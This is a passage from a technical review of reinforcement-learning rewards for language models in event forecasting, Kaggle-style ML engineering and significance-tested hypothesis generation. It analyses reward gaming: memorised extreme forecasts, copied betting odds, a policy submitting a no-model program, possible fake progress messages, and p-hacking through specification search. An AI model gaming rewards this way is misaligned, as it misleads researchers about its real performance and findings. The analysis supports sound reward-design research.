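| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 110,000 | Brier | 0.215 | 0.190 | OpenAI's o1: 0.202; Polymarket prices: 0.151 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | Log | 0.247 | 0.179 | Qwen3-235B: 0.211 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7,076 | Brier | 0.186 | 0.165 | Always answering 28.5%, the share of events that happened: 0.204 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 106B | 1,028 events on 3,965 event-dates | Brier, all options | 0.731 | 0.626 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.624 |

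Training helped in every row, but the 14B model's lead over o1 is less certain than it looks in the table. Its score of 0.190 comes from combining seven sampled forecasts. Another version, trained with a modified GRPO, scored 0.192, and its lead over o1 was not statistically significant. Both versions were well behind the market. Even so, in a simulation that bet on every test question, the seven-sample version would have made a profit of $52 on stakes of $433, compared with $39 for o1. Nearly all of its profit came from questions to which the market gave a probability between 40% and 60%.

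AlphaBet also did worse than the market, but it raised the share of questions on which the option rated most likely was correct from 41.6% to 50.5%. On a second benchmark, FutureX, it lowered the Brier score from 0.612 to 0.528.

Much of the improvement comes from setting probabilities better rather than from knowing more. In the scoring-rule comparison, by a statistical model's estimate, about 60% of the gain from either the Brier or the log reward came from reducing bias, the tendency of forecasts to be too high or too low on average. The trained policies also gave low probabilities more often, so part of what they learned may be that most events in such questions don't happen.

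Ye and colleagues separated the two skills by giving the same articles to different models. With identical articles, the trained policy's Brier score was about 0.06 better than the untrained model's, and with no articles it was still 0.035 better. Giving the untrained model AlphaBet's articles instead of its own improved its score by only 0.016.

The choice among proper scoring rules made less difference than training itself. The five rewards gave Brier scores from 0.165 to 0.173, and the worst score came from a rule that puts most of its weight on forecasts near 0.5. The Brier reward scored 0.0005 better than the log reward in the main experiment, but the log reward scored 0.0011 better on average when Turtel and colleagues trained each version three times. In those repeated runs, the log reward also had a lower average calibration error, 0.043 against 0.066 for the Brier reward.

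These experiments all used past events. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on events that had not happened yet. Each evening the models searched the web and forecast the answers to 500 questions due to resolve the next day. The following evening, the software looked up the outcomes, computed Brier rewards and updated the weights. Over eight days, accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved. However, the models could look up betting odds, so they may have partly learned to find and copy them.

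### One outcome is a noisy label

Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.7 and the policy samples forecasts of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The forecast of 0.9 gets the highest reward if the event happens, and 0.5 gets it if the event doesn't. The correct forecast, 0.7, never gets the highest reward on a single question, but it has the highest average reward over many.

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, measured how much this noise harms training, using school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. He replaced each answer with 100 or 0 by a weighted coin flip, with the original answer as the percentage chance of getting 100. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached about 75% accuracy when the reward used the true answers, but 65% when it used the coin flips. Rewarding only the answer's format gave about 67.5%, so the model learned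 nothing useful about the answers from 512 problems with noisy labels.

On real forecasting questions, Levy's outcome-trained policies ended up answering 50% every time. He had more success using Polymarket prices as labels. The resulting 1.5B model's forecasts were closer to market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, a much larger model. But that test measures agreement with the market rather than accuracy about events, and a policy that copied the market perfectly could never be more accurate than the market.

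The larger experiments show that outcomes alone can work as labels when there are thousands of questions. Levy's failure may also be partly due to his version of GRPO. In a note added in 2026, he wrote that dividing by the group's standard deviation weakened his outcome-based results. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, suggest using market prices as labels where the training set has few similar events, and outcomes where it has many.

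### How dividing by the spread distorts the reward

A proper scoring rule depends on the size of its penalties, and standard GRPO loses that size when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For example, an event might have a true chance of 0.8, and a group might contain two forecasts, 0.8 and 0.9.

| | Event happens (80%) | Event does not happen (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
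| Brier reward for 0.8 | −0.04 | −0.64 | −0.16 |
| Brier reward for 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.17 |
| Advantage of 0.9 after the division | +1 | −1 | +0.6 |

A forecast of 0.9 scores slightly better than the correct forecast when the event happens and much worse when it doesn't, so the correct forecast has the higher average reward. After the division, the gain and the loss count equally, so the update favours 0.9 because it scores better more often.

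Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this effect in a simulation with known true chances. With the division, the policy forecast the highest available probability whenever the true chance was above 0.5 and the lowest whenever it was below. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it, while accuracy was almost the same (67% and 68%). Accuracy depends only on which side of 50% each forecast falls, so a model can be severely overconfident without losing accuracy.

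Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to questions with several options. For large groups, they proved that the division replaces the true probability q(k) of option k with a different target:

target(k) ∝ q(k) / (σ(k) + ε)

σ(k) is the standard deviation of the policy's rewards when k is the answer, and ε is a small constant. In the example above, σ is 0.015 if the event happens and 0.085 if it does not. A policy that gives those two forecasts equally often is therefore pushed towards about 0.96 instead of 0.8. With more than two options, the distortion can also flatten the forecast or move probability between options.

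To test this, Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division, using each of two rewards. They scored 3,188 forecasts from each version and gave unusable answers the worst possible score.

| Reward | Division | Unusable answers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 121 | 0.763 |
| Brier | No | 3 | 0.673 |
| Log | Yes | 10 | 0.779 |
| Log | No | 13 | 0.687 |

Both versions with the division scored worse than the untrained model's 0.731. Unusable answers explain part of the gap under the Brier reward, but not under the log reward, where the numbers of unusable answers were similar. The gap remained when Ye and colleagues compared only usable forecasts. The difference in accuracy was not significant. None of the successful policies in the earlier table used the division.

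### Forecasts that drift towards 0 or 1

In their Polymarket experiments, Turtel and colleagues found that 39.3% of forecasts from standard GRPO were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% when they removed the division by the standard deviation of rewards. One answer described an event's probability as "almost zero" and then gave exactly 0. Another gave a probability of 1 "unless I'm missing something".

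Even without the division, forecasts can still drift to the extremes. A resolved question always has the same outcome, so a policy trained on it repeatedly can get a higher reward by memorizing the answer than by estimating the probability. The best forecast for that question is then 0 or 1, even under a proper scoring rule. Turtel and colleagues saw severe overfitting when they repeated questions, so they went through the data once in chronological order.

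Lee and colleagues also warn that extreme forecasts after long training may mean the policy has stopped searching and reasoning properly, and they suggest stopping training early. Ye and colleagues paired each outcome with about four forecast dates and used a separate validation set to choose which version of the policy to keep.

### Information from after the forecast date

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways that information from after the forecast date can reach a forecaster. In feature leakage, the inputs contain it, for example because a search tool returns an article with the wrong date. In parametric leakage, the model already learned the outcome during its original training. Either can inflate test scores. During training, leakage can also reward the model for finding or recalling answers that won't exist when it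 makes a real forecast.

For their Polymarket test set, Turtel and colleagues took three precautions:

- Every forecast date came after the last training question had resolved.
- They kept only questions originally scheduled to close by the time they built the dataset. Otherwise, a question such as "Will X happen before 2030?" could enter the set early only because X had happened.
- OpenAI's o3 checked the news for information that nobody should have had on the forecast date, and they removed the affected questions.

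Parametric leakage also limits the supply of training questions. Lee and colleagues note that a newer model's pretraining data covers more of the past, which leaves fewer resolved questions for it to learn from. The live FutureWorld setup avoids this problem because the outcomes don't exist yet when the model makes its forecasts.

AlphaBet's main theoretical result depends on there being no leakage. Ye and colleagues prove that maximising the expected proper score is equivalent to minimising the sum of two gaps. The information gap is the loss from missing relevant evidence that was available on the forecast date. The reporting gap is the loss from turning the evidence found into the wrong probability. The proof requires two conditions:

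- Once everything published by the forecast date is known, the evidence the agent has gathered and any notes from earlier dates add no information about the outcome.
- Once that evidence and those notes are known, the forecast itself adds no information about the outcome.

A misdated article can break the first condition. A policy that remembers the outcome breaks the second, because its forecast tracks the outcome more closely than its evidence allows. Training repeatedly on the same question can also break the second condition.

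### Answers without a usable probability

Policies sometimes write an answer from which the software can't extract a probability. If such answers received a reward of 0, the highest possible Brier reward, the policy would learn to produce them. A reward of −0.25 would still make failing to answer as good as saying 50%.

The training experiments therefore give unusable answers a score at least as bad as that of the worst valid forecast. This score is −1 for the ordinary Brier reward and −2 for AlphaBet's version for questions with several options, which also penalizes bad formatting separately. In the scoring-rule comparison, the log reward was −8 for an unusable answer and about −6.9 for the worst valid forecast.

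An answer can end in a valid number and still contain unreadable text. Without the division by the standard deviation, some of the Polymarket policy's answers switched between English and Chinese in mid-sentence or contained gibberish. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for foreign-language passages, nonsense and missing explanations, which made the problem less common but did not eliminate it.

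### What the score leaves unchecked

The Brier and log rewards depend only on the final probability and the outcome. In the scoring-rule comparison, average answer length ranged from 363 to 2,692 tokens depending on the reward, but the Brier scores at these extremes were 0.168 and 0.173. Lee and colleagues point out that a policy can earn reward on forecasting questions without sound reasoning. On that test set, for example, a policy that ignored all evidence about the event and always answered 28.5% would score better than one that always answered 50%.

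A coherent explanation doesn't prove good reasoning either, because agents can reach conclusions that their earlier steps don't support, as Xu and colleagues note. Developers can score the reasoning against a rubric, an approach that *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) discusses. If an AI judge applies the rubric, though, the reward is no longer purely statistical.

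Forecast rewards also work only for questions whose outcomes become known. Over five days, FutureWorld found no outcome for an average of 35.65% of its questions at the scheduled time and discarded them. AlphaBet needs a fixed list of possible outcomes before training. These requirements favour events reported promptly and in a standard form.

For vaguer questions, such as whether ChatGPT had a positive impact on English education, Lee and colleagues suggest using a model's later, better-informed prediction as the label. But this replaces the recorded outcome with a model's judgement. A scientific hypothesis can become a forecasting question if someone runs an experiment to test it, as in the gene study.

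## Rewards for the held-out performance of a model the agent builds

An agent can also earn its reward by writing a program that trains a model to make the predictions, as in the earlier example of hospital patients. Any program whose model predicts well earns a high reward, so nobody has to supply a reference program. The score is usually an average over many cases, which makes it less noisy than a score based on a single event. The main drawback is the computation needed to train a model for every reward.

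### From a task description to a reward

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, used tasks from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. One competition concerns an online forum where people ask strangers for free pizza, and entrants predict which requests succeeded. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The policy reads a description of the task, the metric and a sample of the data.
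2. It writes a plan of three to five sentences and a program.
3. The program trains a model, such as a random forest, on requests with known outcomes and predicts the outcomes of the others.
4. A grader compares the predictions with hidden labels. The metric here is the AUC, the chance that a successful request gets a higher predicted probability than an unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5.
5. The training algorithm, PPO, uses this score as the reward and updates the policy's weights.

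In this loop, the random forest learns about pizza requests and is no longer needed once it has a score, while the language model learns which kinds of program score well.

### A small trained model against larger prompted ones

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 12 tasks from MLE-bench, a collection of Kaggle competitions for testing agents. They chose tasks on which the untrained model could produce a valid submission. Each task had its own training run of one to three days on eight GPUs. They sampled 128 programs from each trained policy and reported the best score.

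The comparison models had fixed weights and searched for good programs with AIDE. AIDE is a scaffold, which is software that prompts a model repeatedly and manages its attempts. It stores solutions in a tree and saves the best one. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Task | Better score | Untrained Qwen with AIDE | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AIDE | Trained Qwen, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
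| Insults in comments | Higher | 0.870 | none valid | 0.895 |
| Essay grades | Higher | 0.331 | 0.794 | 0.746 |
| Pizza requests | Higher | 0.589 | 0.627 | 0.663 |
| Sentiment phrases in tweets | Higher | 0.027 | 0.448 | 0.596 |
| Tabular data, May 2022 | Higher | 0.787 | 0.743 | 0.913 |
| Tabular data, December 2021 | Higher | 0.827 | 0.645 | 0.951 |
| Similar phrases in patents | Higher | 0.065 | 0.805 | 0.527 |
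| Plant diseases | Higher | 0.628 | 0.990 | 0.970 |
| Leaf species | Lower | 0.884 | 0.436 | 0.124 |
| Transparent conductors | Lower | 0.178 | 0.083 | 0.059 |
| Authors of horror stories | Lower | 0.596 | 0.701 | 0.404 |
| Preferences between chatbots | Lower | 11.48 | 2.211 | 1.081 |

Yang and colleagues report that the trained model outperformed Claude on 8 of the 12 tasks, with an average improvement of 22% across all tasks. The eight don't include the insults task, where Claude produced no valid submission. The 22% is an average of relative changes, which range from 72% less error on leaf species to a 35% lower score on patents. The results in the table give this average if the insults task counts as no change.

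Some of the wins are less certain than others. Claude's average of 0.645 on the December 2021 data has a standard error of 0.315, so its three runs must have differed greatly. GPT-4o scored 0.957 on that task after searching for 100 hours, slightly above the trained model's score. The trained model beat all the larger prompted models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, on seven tasks.

The win on leaf species also depended on having the policy improve an earlier program, instead of starting from scratch, in half of the training prompts. Without these prompts, its error was 0.469, slightly worse than Claude's.

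### The reward and the result used the same labels

The same grader, using the same hidden labels, produced both the training rewards and the scores in the table. Those labels were therefore a validation set, and the experiment had no test set. The trained model's scores include any gain from overfitting to those labels, and the validation-test gap is unknown.

The prompted models received no feedback from hidden scores. *MLExpert* (Du, Shi et al., 2026) describes the rules of MLE-bench, under which an agent must build its own validation set from the public data and the hidden labels are used only to score the final submission. Claude's search had to pick a program without knowing its hidden score, while the trained policy had already received thousands of hidden scores as rewards.

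Reporting the best of 128 samples means selecting again on the same labels. Suppose 128 programs all have a true AUC of 0.65, and their scores vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest score would average about 0.676.

Yang and colleagues also varied the number of samples. On the pizza task, the best score was 0.621 with 8 samples, 0.663 with 64 or 128, and 0.661 with 256. Drawing more than 64 samples did not raise the best score, so luck in the final draw probably doesn't explain the whole lead over Claude's 0.627. However, this check cannot detect overfitting during training, because it reuses the same labels rather than a test set.

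The experiment shows that weight updates can make a small model much better at raising a particular score. On all 12 tasks, the trained Qwen beat the untrained Qwen with AIDE. Yang and colleagues also tried imitation, fine-tuning the model on its own best programs for the pizza task, but this worked less well, raising the score only from 0.60 to 0.62.

### Why fast programs dominate the updates

The programs take from under a second to many minutes to run. To avoid waiting for the slowest ones, training software runs many at once and updates the policy when enough of them have finished. Fast programs then make up too much of each update. On the pizza task, the policy settled on a logistic regression that ran in less than a second and scored 0.64, although slower programs scored 0.65.

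Let π(x) be the probability that the policy writes program x, Δt(x) the program's running time, and A(x) its advantage. Yang and colleagues estimate the number of runs that finish in a period T as

n(x) ≈ π(x) × T / Δt(x)

Each finished run changes the policy's weights in proportion to ∇log π(x) × A(x), where ∇log π(x) is the direction that makes x more probable. The total contribution of program x is therefore

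G(x) ≈ π(x) × T / Δt(x) × ∇log π(x) × A(x)

An unbiased update would weight each program by its probability, without the division by Δt(x). The remedy is to multiply each run's contribution by its running time, which cancels the division:

G′(x) ≈ π(x) × T × ∇log π(x) × A(x)

The table applies this to two equally likely programs.

| | 10-second program | 100-second program |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
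| Finished runs in 1,000 seconds | 50 | 5 |
| Total weight without the correction | 50 | 5 |
| Total weight with the correction | 50 × 10 = 500 | 5 × 100 = 500 |

In practice, the software also divides each running time by the batch average so that the updates don't become too large.

The correction is exact only if the computers divide their time between programs in proportion to π. If each computer drew a new program whenever it finished one, and no runs were lost, both programs would finish equally often in the long run, so multiplying by running time would favour the slow one. The correction also can't help a program that always times out, because that program never contributes to an update.

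With the correction, the policy found slower but better programs on the pizza task, such as one using gradient boosting that scored 0.67. Average running times still fell during training. Across tasks, the best programs scored 3.85% higher than those found with standard PPO.

Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, instead penalise running time. They subtract ρ × Δt from each reward, where Δt is the program's running time and ρ estimates the reward good programs earn per second. If ρ were 0.001, a program that scored 0.65 in 100 seconds would get 0.55, and one that scored 0.64 in one second would get 0.639. This favours quick programs, a bias the duration correction was meant to counteract, but it makes sense when the agent has a fixed time budget and can use the saved time for more attempts. With a 4-billion-parameter model,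 they report an average improvement of 19.2% over ordinary reinforcement learning across 20 of 22 MLE-bench tasks, within the same time budget.

### Partial credit for programs that fail

Most of a small model's early programs crash. If every crash gets the same reward, the policy can't learn that a program that fails while saving its predictions is nearly right. Yang and colleagues therefore gave failed programs partial credit. They had another copy of Qwen2.5-3B insert up to seven print statements into each program, with messages such as "loaded data" and "trained model". A pattern-matching rule adds 0.1 to a failed program's reward for each message that appears in its output.

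| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| The program can't import its packages | −10 |
| It imports them but crashes while loading the data | −9.9 |
| It prints all seven messages but saves no valid submission | −9.3 |
| It saves a valid submission | The actual score, such as 0.64 |

The copy that inserts the messages is frozen because a policy that inserted them itself could learn to print "trained model" without training anything. The policy might still write code that prints the expected messages, but false messages can add at most 0.7 to the reward, while a valid submission adds about 10.

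Partial credit mattered more than the duration correction. It improved the best programs by 22.06% over standard PPO. Without partial credit, one training run on a plant disease task never produced a valid submission.

Sparse rewards can also lead a policy to avoid machine learning. In the tweet task, the agent has to pick out the words that express a tweet's sentiment. The metric is Jaccard similarity, the number of words shared by the chosen phrase and the correct one, divided by the number of distinct words in the two together. In one run, the policy settled on a program that trained no model and instead used this formula to compare each word with the whole tweet, then submitted the closest match. In the code printed in the paper, every word in a tweet gets the same similarity, so the program would always choose the first word.

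That program didn't use the hidden labels or alter the grader. It earned a valid score, which was far better than the −10 for a crash, so the policy had little incentive to write a more complicated program that might crash. Partial credit slightly reduces the penalty for failed attempts at real models, but it does not penalise a valid program that trains no model.

### Training on some tasks and testing on others

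A policy trained on one competition may learn only how to do well in that competition. Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *ML-Agent*, trained a single 7-billion-parameter model on nine tasks and tested it on ten others. It first learned to imitate 10,000 recorded sessions of an agent based on GPT-4o mini. Running whole sessions during reinforcement learning would have been slow, so the policy started from saved points in those sessions and took one step at a time. For a successful edit to the code, the reward was

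reward = (new score − old score) / (best human score − starting score)

Suppose the original program has an accuracy of 0.60 and the best human entry 0.90. An edit that raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.76 earns 0.06 / 0.30, or 0.2. Errors and invalid actions earn −1. Steps that don't edit the code and failures such as running out of memory earn 0.

On the ten unseen tasks, the trained agent improved the original programs' scores by 15.9% on average. Imitation alone gave almost no improvement. The gain grew with the number of tasks used in reinforcement learning, from about 3% with three tasks to 6% with six and 16% with nine. However, two of the ten test tasks, identifying whales and cleaning up scanned documents, account for almost four fifths of the gain, and the average over the other eight is about 4%.

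Three studies from 2026 used many more training tasks. All three tested on MLE-Bench Lite, a set of 22 easier competitions from MLE-bench, and kept those competitions out of training. Their main measure was the share of tasks on which the agent's score would have won a medal in the original competition.

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AceGRPO*, trained on 134 competitions. Metrics differ between competitions, so the reward uses the agent's rank among the human entrants. Finishing 200th out of 1,000 gives 0.8, and part of the reward depends on how much the agent has improved on its previous program. Cai and colleagues also addressed the problem that GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. Their method prefers starting points with a high value of

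learning potential = standard deviation of the group's rewards × (1 − their mean)

This is zero when every attempt fails and low when every attempt does well. If half the attempts earn 0.2 and half earn 0.8, it is 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15.

In the Meta study *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language models to generate 848 artificial tasks with only 50 to 200 examples each. The small datasets cut the average running time from 196 seconds to 14, which made it practical to wait for complete sessions. They also make the scores noisy. With 100 test cases and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points. The reward reduces the effect of small differences by giving fixed amounts for reaching thresholds, such as 0.3 for a valid submission and 0.2 more for the bronze level.

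Du and colleagues collected 288 competitions and trained a 35-billion-parameter model to run long series of experiments. Each experiment's reward applies to every decision made since the previous experiment. The reward is −1 for a program error, about −0.4 for a valid result without a medal, 1 for bronze or silver and 2 for gold, adjusted by up to 0.2 in either direction depending on whether the score improved. The model can learn from each experiment as it finishes, which reduced the share of training time spent waiting for data from 87.6% under GRPO to 39.3%.

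| Study | Training tasks | Medals, untrained | Medals after imitation | Medals after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | 134 competitions | 27.3% | 36.4% | 51.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues, 30B model | 848 artificial tasks | 13.6% | 22.7% | 27.3% |
| Du and colleagues | 288 competitions | 37.9% | 62.1% | 72.7% |

These results are better evidence of general skill than those of Yang and colleagues, because the policies never received rewards from the test competitions. The size of the gains is less certain. With 22 tasks, each medal adds 4.5 percentage points to the medal rate, so Zhou and colleagues' 30B model won three more medals than before training and one more than after imitation. Its medal rate did not change when it worked with the AIDE scaffold.

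Ordinary GRPO was no better than imitation in the two studies that compared them. It reached 34.8% in Cai and colleagues' study. When Du and colleagues applied it to the imitation-trained model, the medal rate fell from 62.1% to 56.1%, though with a standard error of 5.5 points the fall could be due to chance. Imitating demonstrations from other, stronger language models also accounts for about two thirds of the total gain in their study, so rewarding held-out scores added to the gain from imitation rather than replacing it.

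Some of the skill carried over to other kinds of work. Du and colleagues asked their agent to improve a program that directs GPT-4.1 nano, a small model with fixed weights, through problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The agent could test its changes on problems from 2025, and the final test used other years. GPT-4.1 nano solved 23.3% of the test problems with the untrained agent's program, 38.1% with the imitation-trained agent's program and 43.7% with the agent's program after reinforcement learning.

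### Experiment results as rewards for research ideas

Research problems can leave the whole approach open, unlike Kaggle tasks, which specify what to predict. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang et al., 2026) uses experiment results to reward ideas written in ordinary language. The policy, Qwen3-30B, reads the code of an existing training method and proposes an improvement. A separate language model turns the idea into code, and software runs the experiment. Only the policy is trained on the result.

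They set up two research problems:

- Improve a GRPO program that trains a small model to solve mathematics problems. The reward is that model's validation accuracy, and the original program reaches 0.480.
- Improve the pretraining of a small language model within 25 minutes. The reward is 1 divided by the validation loss, and the original program reaches about 0.307.

An idea whose code fails earns 0. The policy sampled 256 ideas per update for the mathematics problem and 128 for pretraining.

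The mean reward rose on both problems, from 0.253 to 0.343 on mathematics after 40 rounds and from 0.194 to 0.246 on pretraining after 68. Both final averages are still below the original programs' scores. Because failures count as 0, the average can also rise because fewer ideas fail, without any idea getting better. If every working pretraining idea only matched the original program, an increase in the share of working ideas from 63% to 80% would produce the same change.

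The reward of the best idea in each round went up and down during training, with no clear upward trend. For research, the best idea's reward matters more than the average, since one very good idea is worth more than many safe ones.

The policy's ideas became much less diverse during training. At the start, 51 of the 128 pretraining ideas were versions of two simple changes, replacing one normalisation layer with another or averaging the model's weights over recent checkpoints. By the end, 119 of the 128 were. The policy's reasoning also became much shorter. Ideas that followed long reasoning failed more often when the software ran them, perhaps because they were more complicated, so the reward favoured short reasoning.

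Search gave better results than training on the same problems. Si and colleagues had frozen models propose ideas over ten rounds, with the results of earlier experiments in the prompt. The best mathematics program reached 69.4%, compared with 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course that had set the same problem. The best pretraining program reached a target loss in 19.7 minutes instead of 35.9, though human experts had reached it in 2.1 minutes. The search used Claude and GPT-5 models, which are stronger than Qwen3-30B, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching instead of training. The researchers didn't test whether the best ideas work at a larger scale or on other data.

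### Why the ideas became more alike

The training objective is the average reward, which favours ideas that reliably work. Suppose a simple change works 90% of the time and earns 0.31 when it does, while an ambitious one works 20% of the time and earns 0.35 when it does. If failures earn 0, their expected rewards are 0.28 and 0.07, so training makes the simple change more probable. Yet if the policy proposed 128 such ambitious ideas, about 26 would work, and each of those would beat the simple change.

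Si and colleagues briefly tried three remedies on the mathematics problem:

- Adding earlier ideas and their results to the prompt brought no clear improvement.
- A bonus for longer outputs stopped the reasoning from shrinking, but the total reward no longer rose.
- A penalty for sharing words with ideas from the previous round kept the ideas from becoming more similar, but the rewards were not markedly better than without it.

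A penalty based on shared words can miss a repeated idea, since two proposals to average checkpoints may use different wording. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) similarly distinguishes surface variety from variety of method in automated research loops that edit code and score it by running it.

*REI* (2026) found the same kind of collapse in ideas for recommender systems, which suggest products or videos. The untrained policy already preferred certain families of methods, and reinforcement learning concentrated its ideas on a few of them. A reward based only on the immediate result can favour methods that raise the metric quickly, such as changing the loss function, over methods that may bring a smaller gain at first but more after further work, such as modelling several interests for each user.

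## Rewards from significance tests

Many research questions are about whether an effect exists, which a prediction score doesn't show directly. A significance test addresses this question, and software can run one on any suitable dataset. The simplest reward would be 1 for a p-value below 0.05 and 0 otherwise, as in the earlier example about commuting and sleep.

### What a reward for p-values below 0.05 would reinforce

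Suppose a policy proposes 1,000 hypotheses and 100 of them are true. Each test has 80% power, meaning it detects a real effect 80% of the time. For the other 900, the null hypothesis (that there is no effect) is correct, and a test gives a p-value below 0.05 in 5% of cases. With one test per hypothesis, the policy makes 80 true discoveries and 45 false ones, so 36% of its discoveries are false.

The policy could instead try 20 independent analyses of each hypothesis and report the lowest p-value. When there is no effect, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

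| | One analysis | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses that pass, out of 100 | 80 | 100 |
| False hypotheses that pass, out of 900 | 45 | 577 |
| Share of discoveries that are false | 36% | 85% |
| Average reward per hypothesis | 0.13 | 0.68 |

Specification search means trying several defensible analyses and reporting the one with the preferred result. Here it raises the average reward more than fivefold, so training would reinforce it.

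Real analyses of one dataset are correlated, which lowers these figures. For example, adding a control variable to a regression often changes the p-value only slightly. If 20 correlated analyses were equivalent to five independent ones, a false hypothesis would pass 23% of the time, and about two thirds of discoveries would be false.

A policy could also earn the reward without any specification search by proposing things everyone knows, such as that taller people weigh more. A careful study that correctly finds no effect would earn 0, the same as a program that crashes.

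Large samples make trivial effects significant too. Suppose people with long commutes sleep 1.2 minutes less per night than other people, and sleep varies between people with a standard deviation of 60 minutes. A study that measures exactly this difference gets a p-value of 0.89 with 100 people in each group and 0.0016 with 50,000 in each. A policy that can choose its data would learn to choose the biggest dataset, where even negligible differences earn the full reward.

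In some fields the reward has to run the other way, because a good theory is one that the data do not reject. *Autonomous Discovery of Particle Physics Theories from Experimental Data* (2026) uses the formula

reward = 10 / (1 + exp(σ − 1))

where σ is the number of standard deviations by which the theory disagrees with the measurements, calculated from a chi-squared test. A disagreement of 1σ earns 5, and one of 5σ earns 0.2. Small samples help here instead of hurting, since imprecise data reject very little. A theory with enough adjustable parameters can also escape rejection without being right.

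### Proposing on one half of the data and testing on the other

Data tend to support the hypotheses they suggested, so the usual solution is to propose hypotheses on one part of the data and test them on another. Researchers have developed this approach for hypotheses written in words, particularly about how two collections of texts differ.

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, fine-tuned GPT-3 to read samples from two collections of text and propose a difference between them, such as that text in one is more often "military-related". A second trained model then ranked the proposals by how often they held in a larger sample. On 54 tasks, a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 matched a human description 7% of the time without fine-tuning and ranking, and 61% of the time with them.

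Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, added a research goal and a split of each collection into an exploration half and a validation half. Their system works as follows:

1. GPT-3 reads the goal and samples from the exploration half, and proposes 60 hypotheses.
2. Flan-T5, a smaller model fine-tuned on crowd workers' judgements, estimates how well each hypothesis fits each text in the exploration half.
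3. A formula subtracts the average for one collection from the average for the other, and a t-test gives a p-value. The system discards hypotheses with p-values above 0.001.
4. For the final check, crowd workers judge texts from the validation half, and a new t-test uses their answers.

The system produced 3,296 discoveries on 675 problems. Human checking was expensive, so the researchers spent about $1,500 checking 21 discoveries, chosen partly because they looked likely to reach a small p-value. Thirteen passed, including the finding that reviews of Air Canada's budget subsidiary mention a lack of legroom more often than reviews of Air Canada itself.

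All 21 had passed the strict threshold on the exploration half, but eight failed on fresh data with human judges. Small samples may explain some of those failures, so 8 in 21 is not an estimate of the false discovery rate. The effects also shrank. The legroom difference was 38 percentage points based on Flan-T5's answers and 16 based on the crowd workers' answers.

In this system the scores only select hypotheses, but Zhong and colleagues also ran a small training experiment with Flan-T5 on the easier task of describing groups of four texts. The model proposed several hypotheses for each problem and scored them by effect size, the size of the difference, rather than by p-value. They then fine-tuned it on its highest-scoring proposals. The model's own score rose from 0.22 to 0.37, while the score from human judgements rose from 0.07 to 0.10. The gain in human judgements was only a fifth as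 large, so replacing p-values with effect sizes does little to improve the reward when the errors of the model being trained can enlarge the measured effect.

Testing on a split also doesn't measure whether a true difference is worth knowing. If the goal is to compare writing style in high-scoring and low-scoring essays, the statement that the first group "achieves higher scores" will pass any test on any sample. Zhong and colleagues therefore had people or language models rate relevance separately. Including the goal in the prompt raised the share of fully relevant hypotheses from 52% to 79%.

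A pattern can also hold up in fresh data and still be misleading. Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, give the example of national parks, which help predict a US politician's party because public land is concentrated in certain states, not because parks are a partisan issue. They therefore compare texts within groups, such as speeches on the same policy area, though the researcher has to know which groups matter. In artificial collections where the relevant topics were rare, this raised the match with the known differences from 0.23 to 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1.

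### Correcting for the number of proposals

*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) considers an automated system that tests 2,000 hypotheses overnight. If none of them were true, about 100 would still have p-values below 0.05. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides this threshold by the number of tests. The new threshold would be 0.000025, which would also exclude many real effects.

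The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported discoveries that are false. The software sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

kth smallest p-value ≤ (k / m) × target rate

It then reports the first k hypotheses. Zhong and colleagues applied this procedure to their 21 discoveries with a target of 10%. For 13 to pass, the thirteenth smallest p-value had to be at most 13/21 × 10%, or 6.2%.

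Both corrections need a complete count of the tests, and one way to get it is to fix the list of hypotheses before looking at the outcome. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, train a network that breaks texts down into interpretable features. A statistical model then picks the features that predict an outcome, such as clicks on a headline, and a language model describes each one in words. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, takes about 10,000 such features from an existing network and tests all of them at once, even with only a few hundred texts. His procedure limits the probability of k or more false discoveries, for a k the researcher chooses. Because the list is fixed, neither a researcher nor an agent can test only the promising features and leave the rest out of the count.

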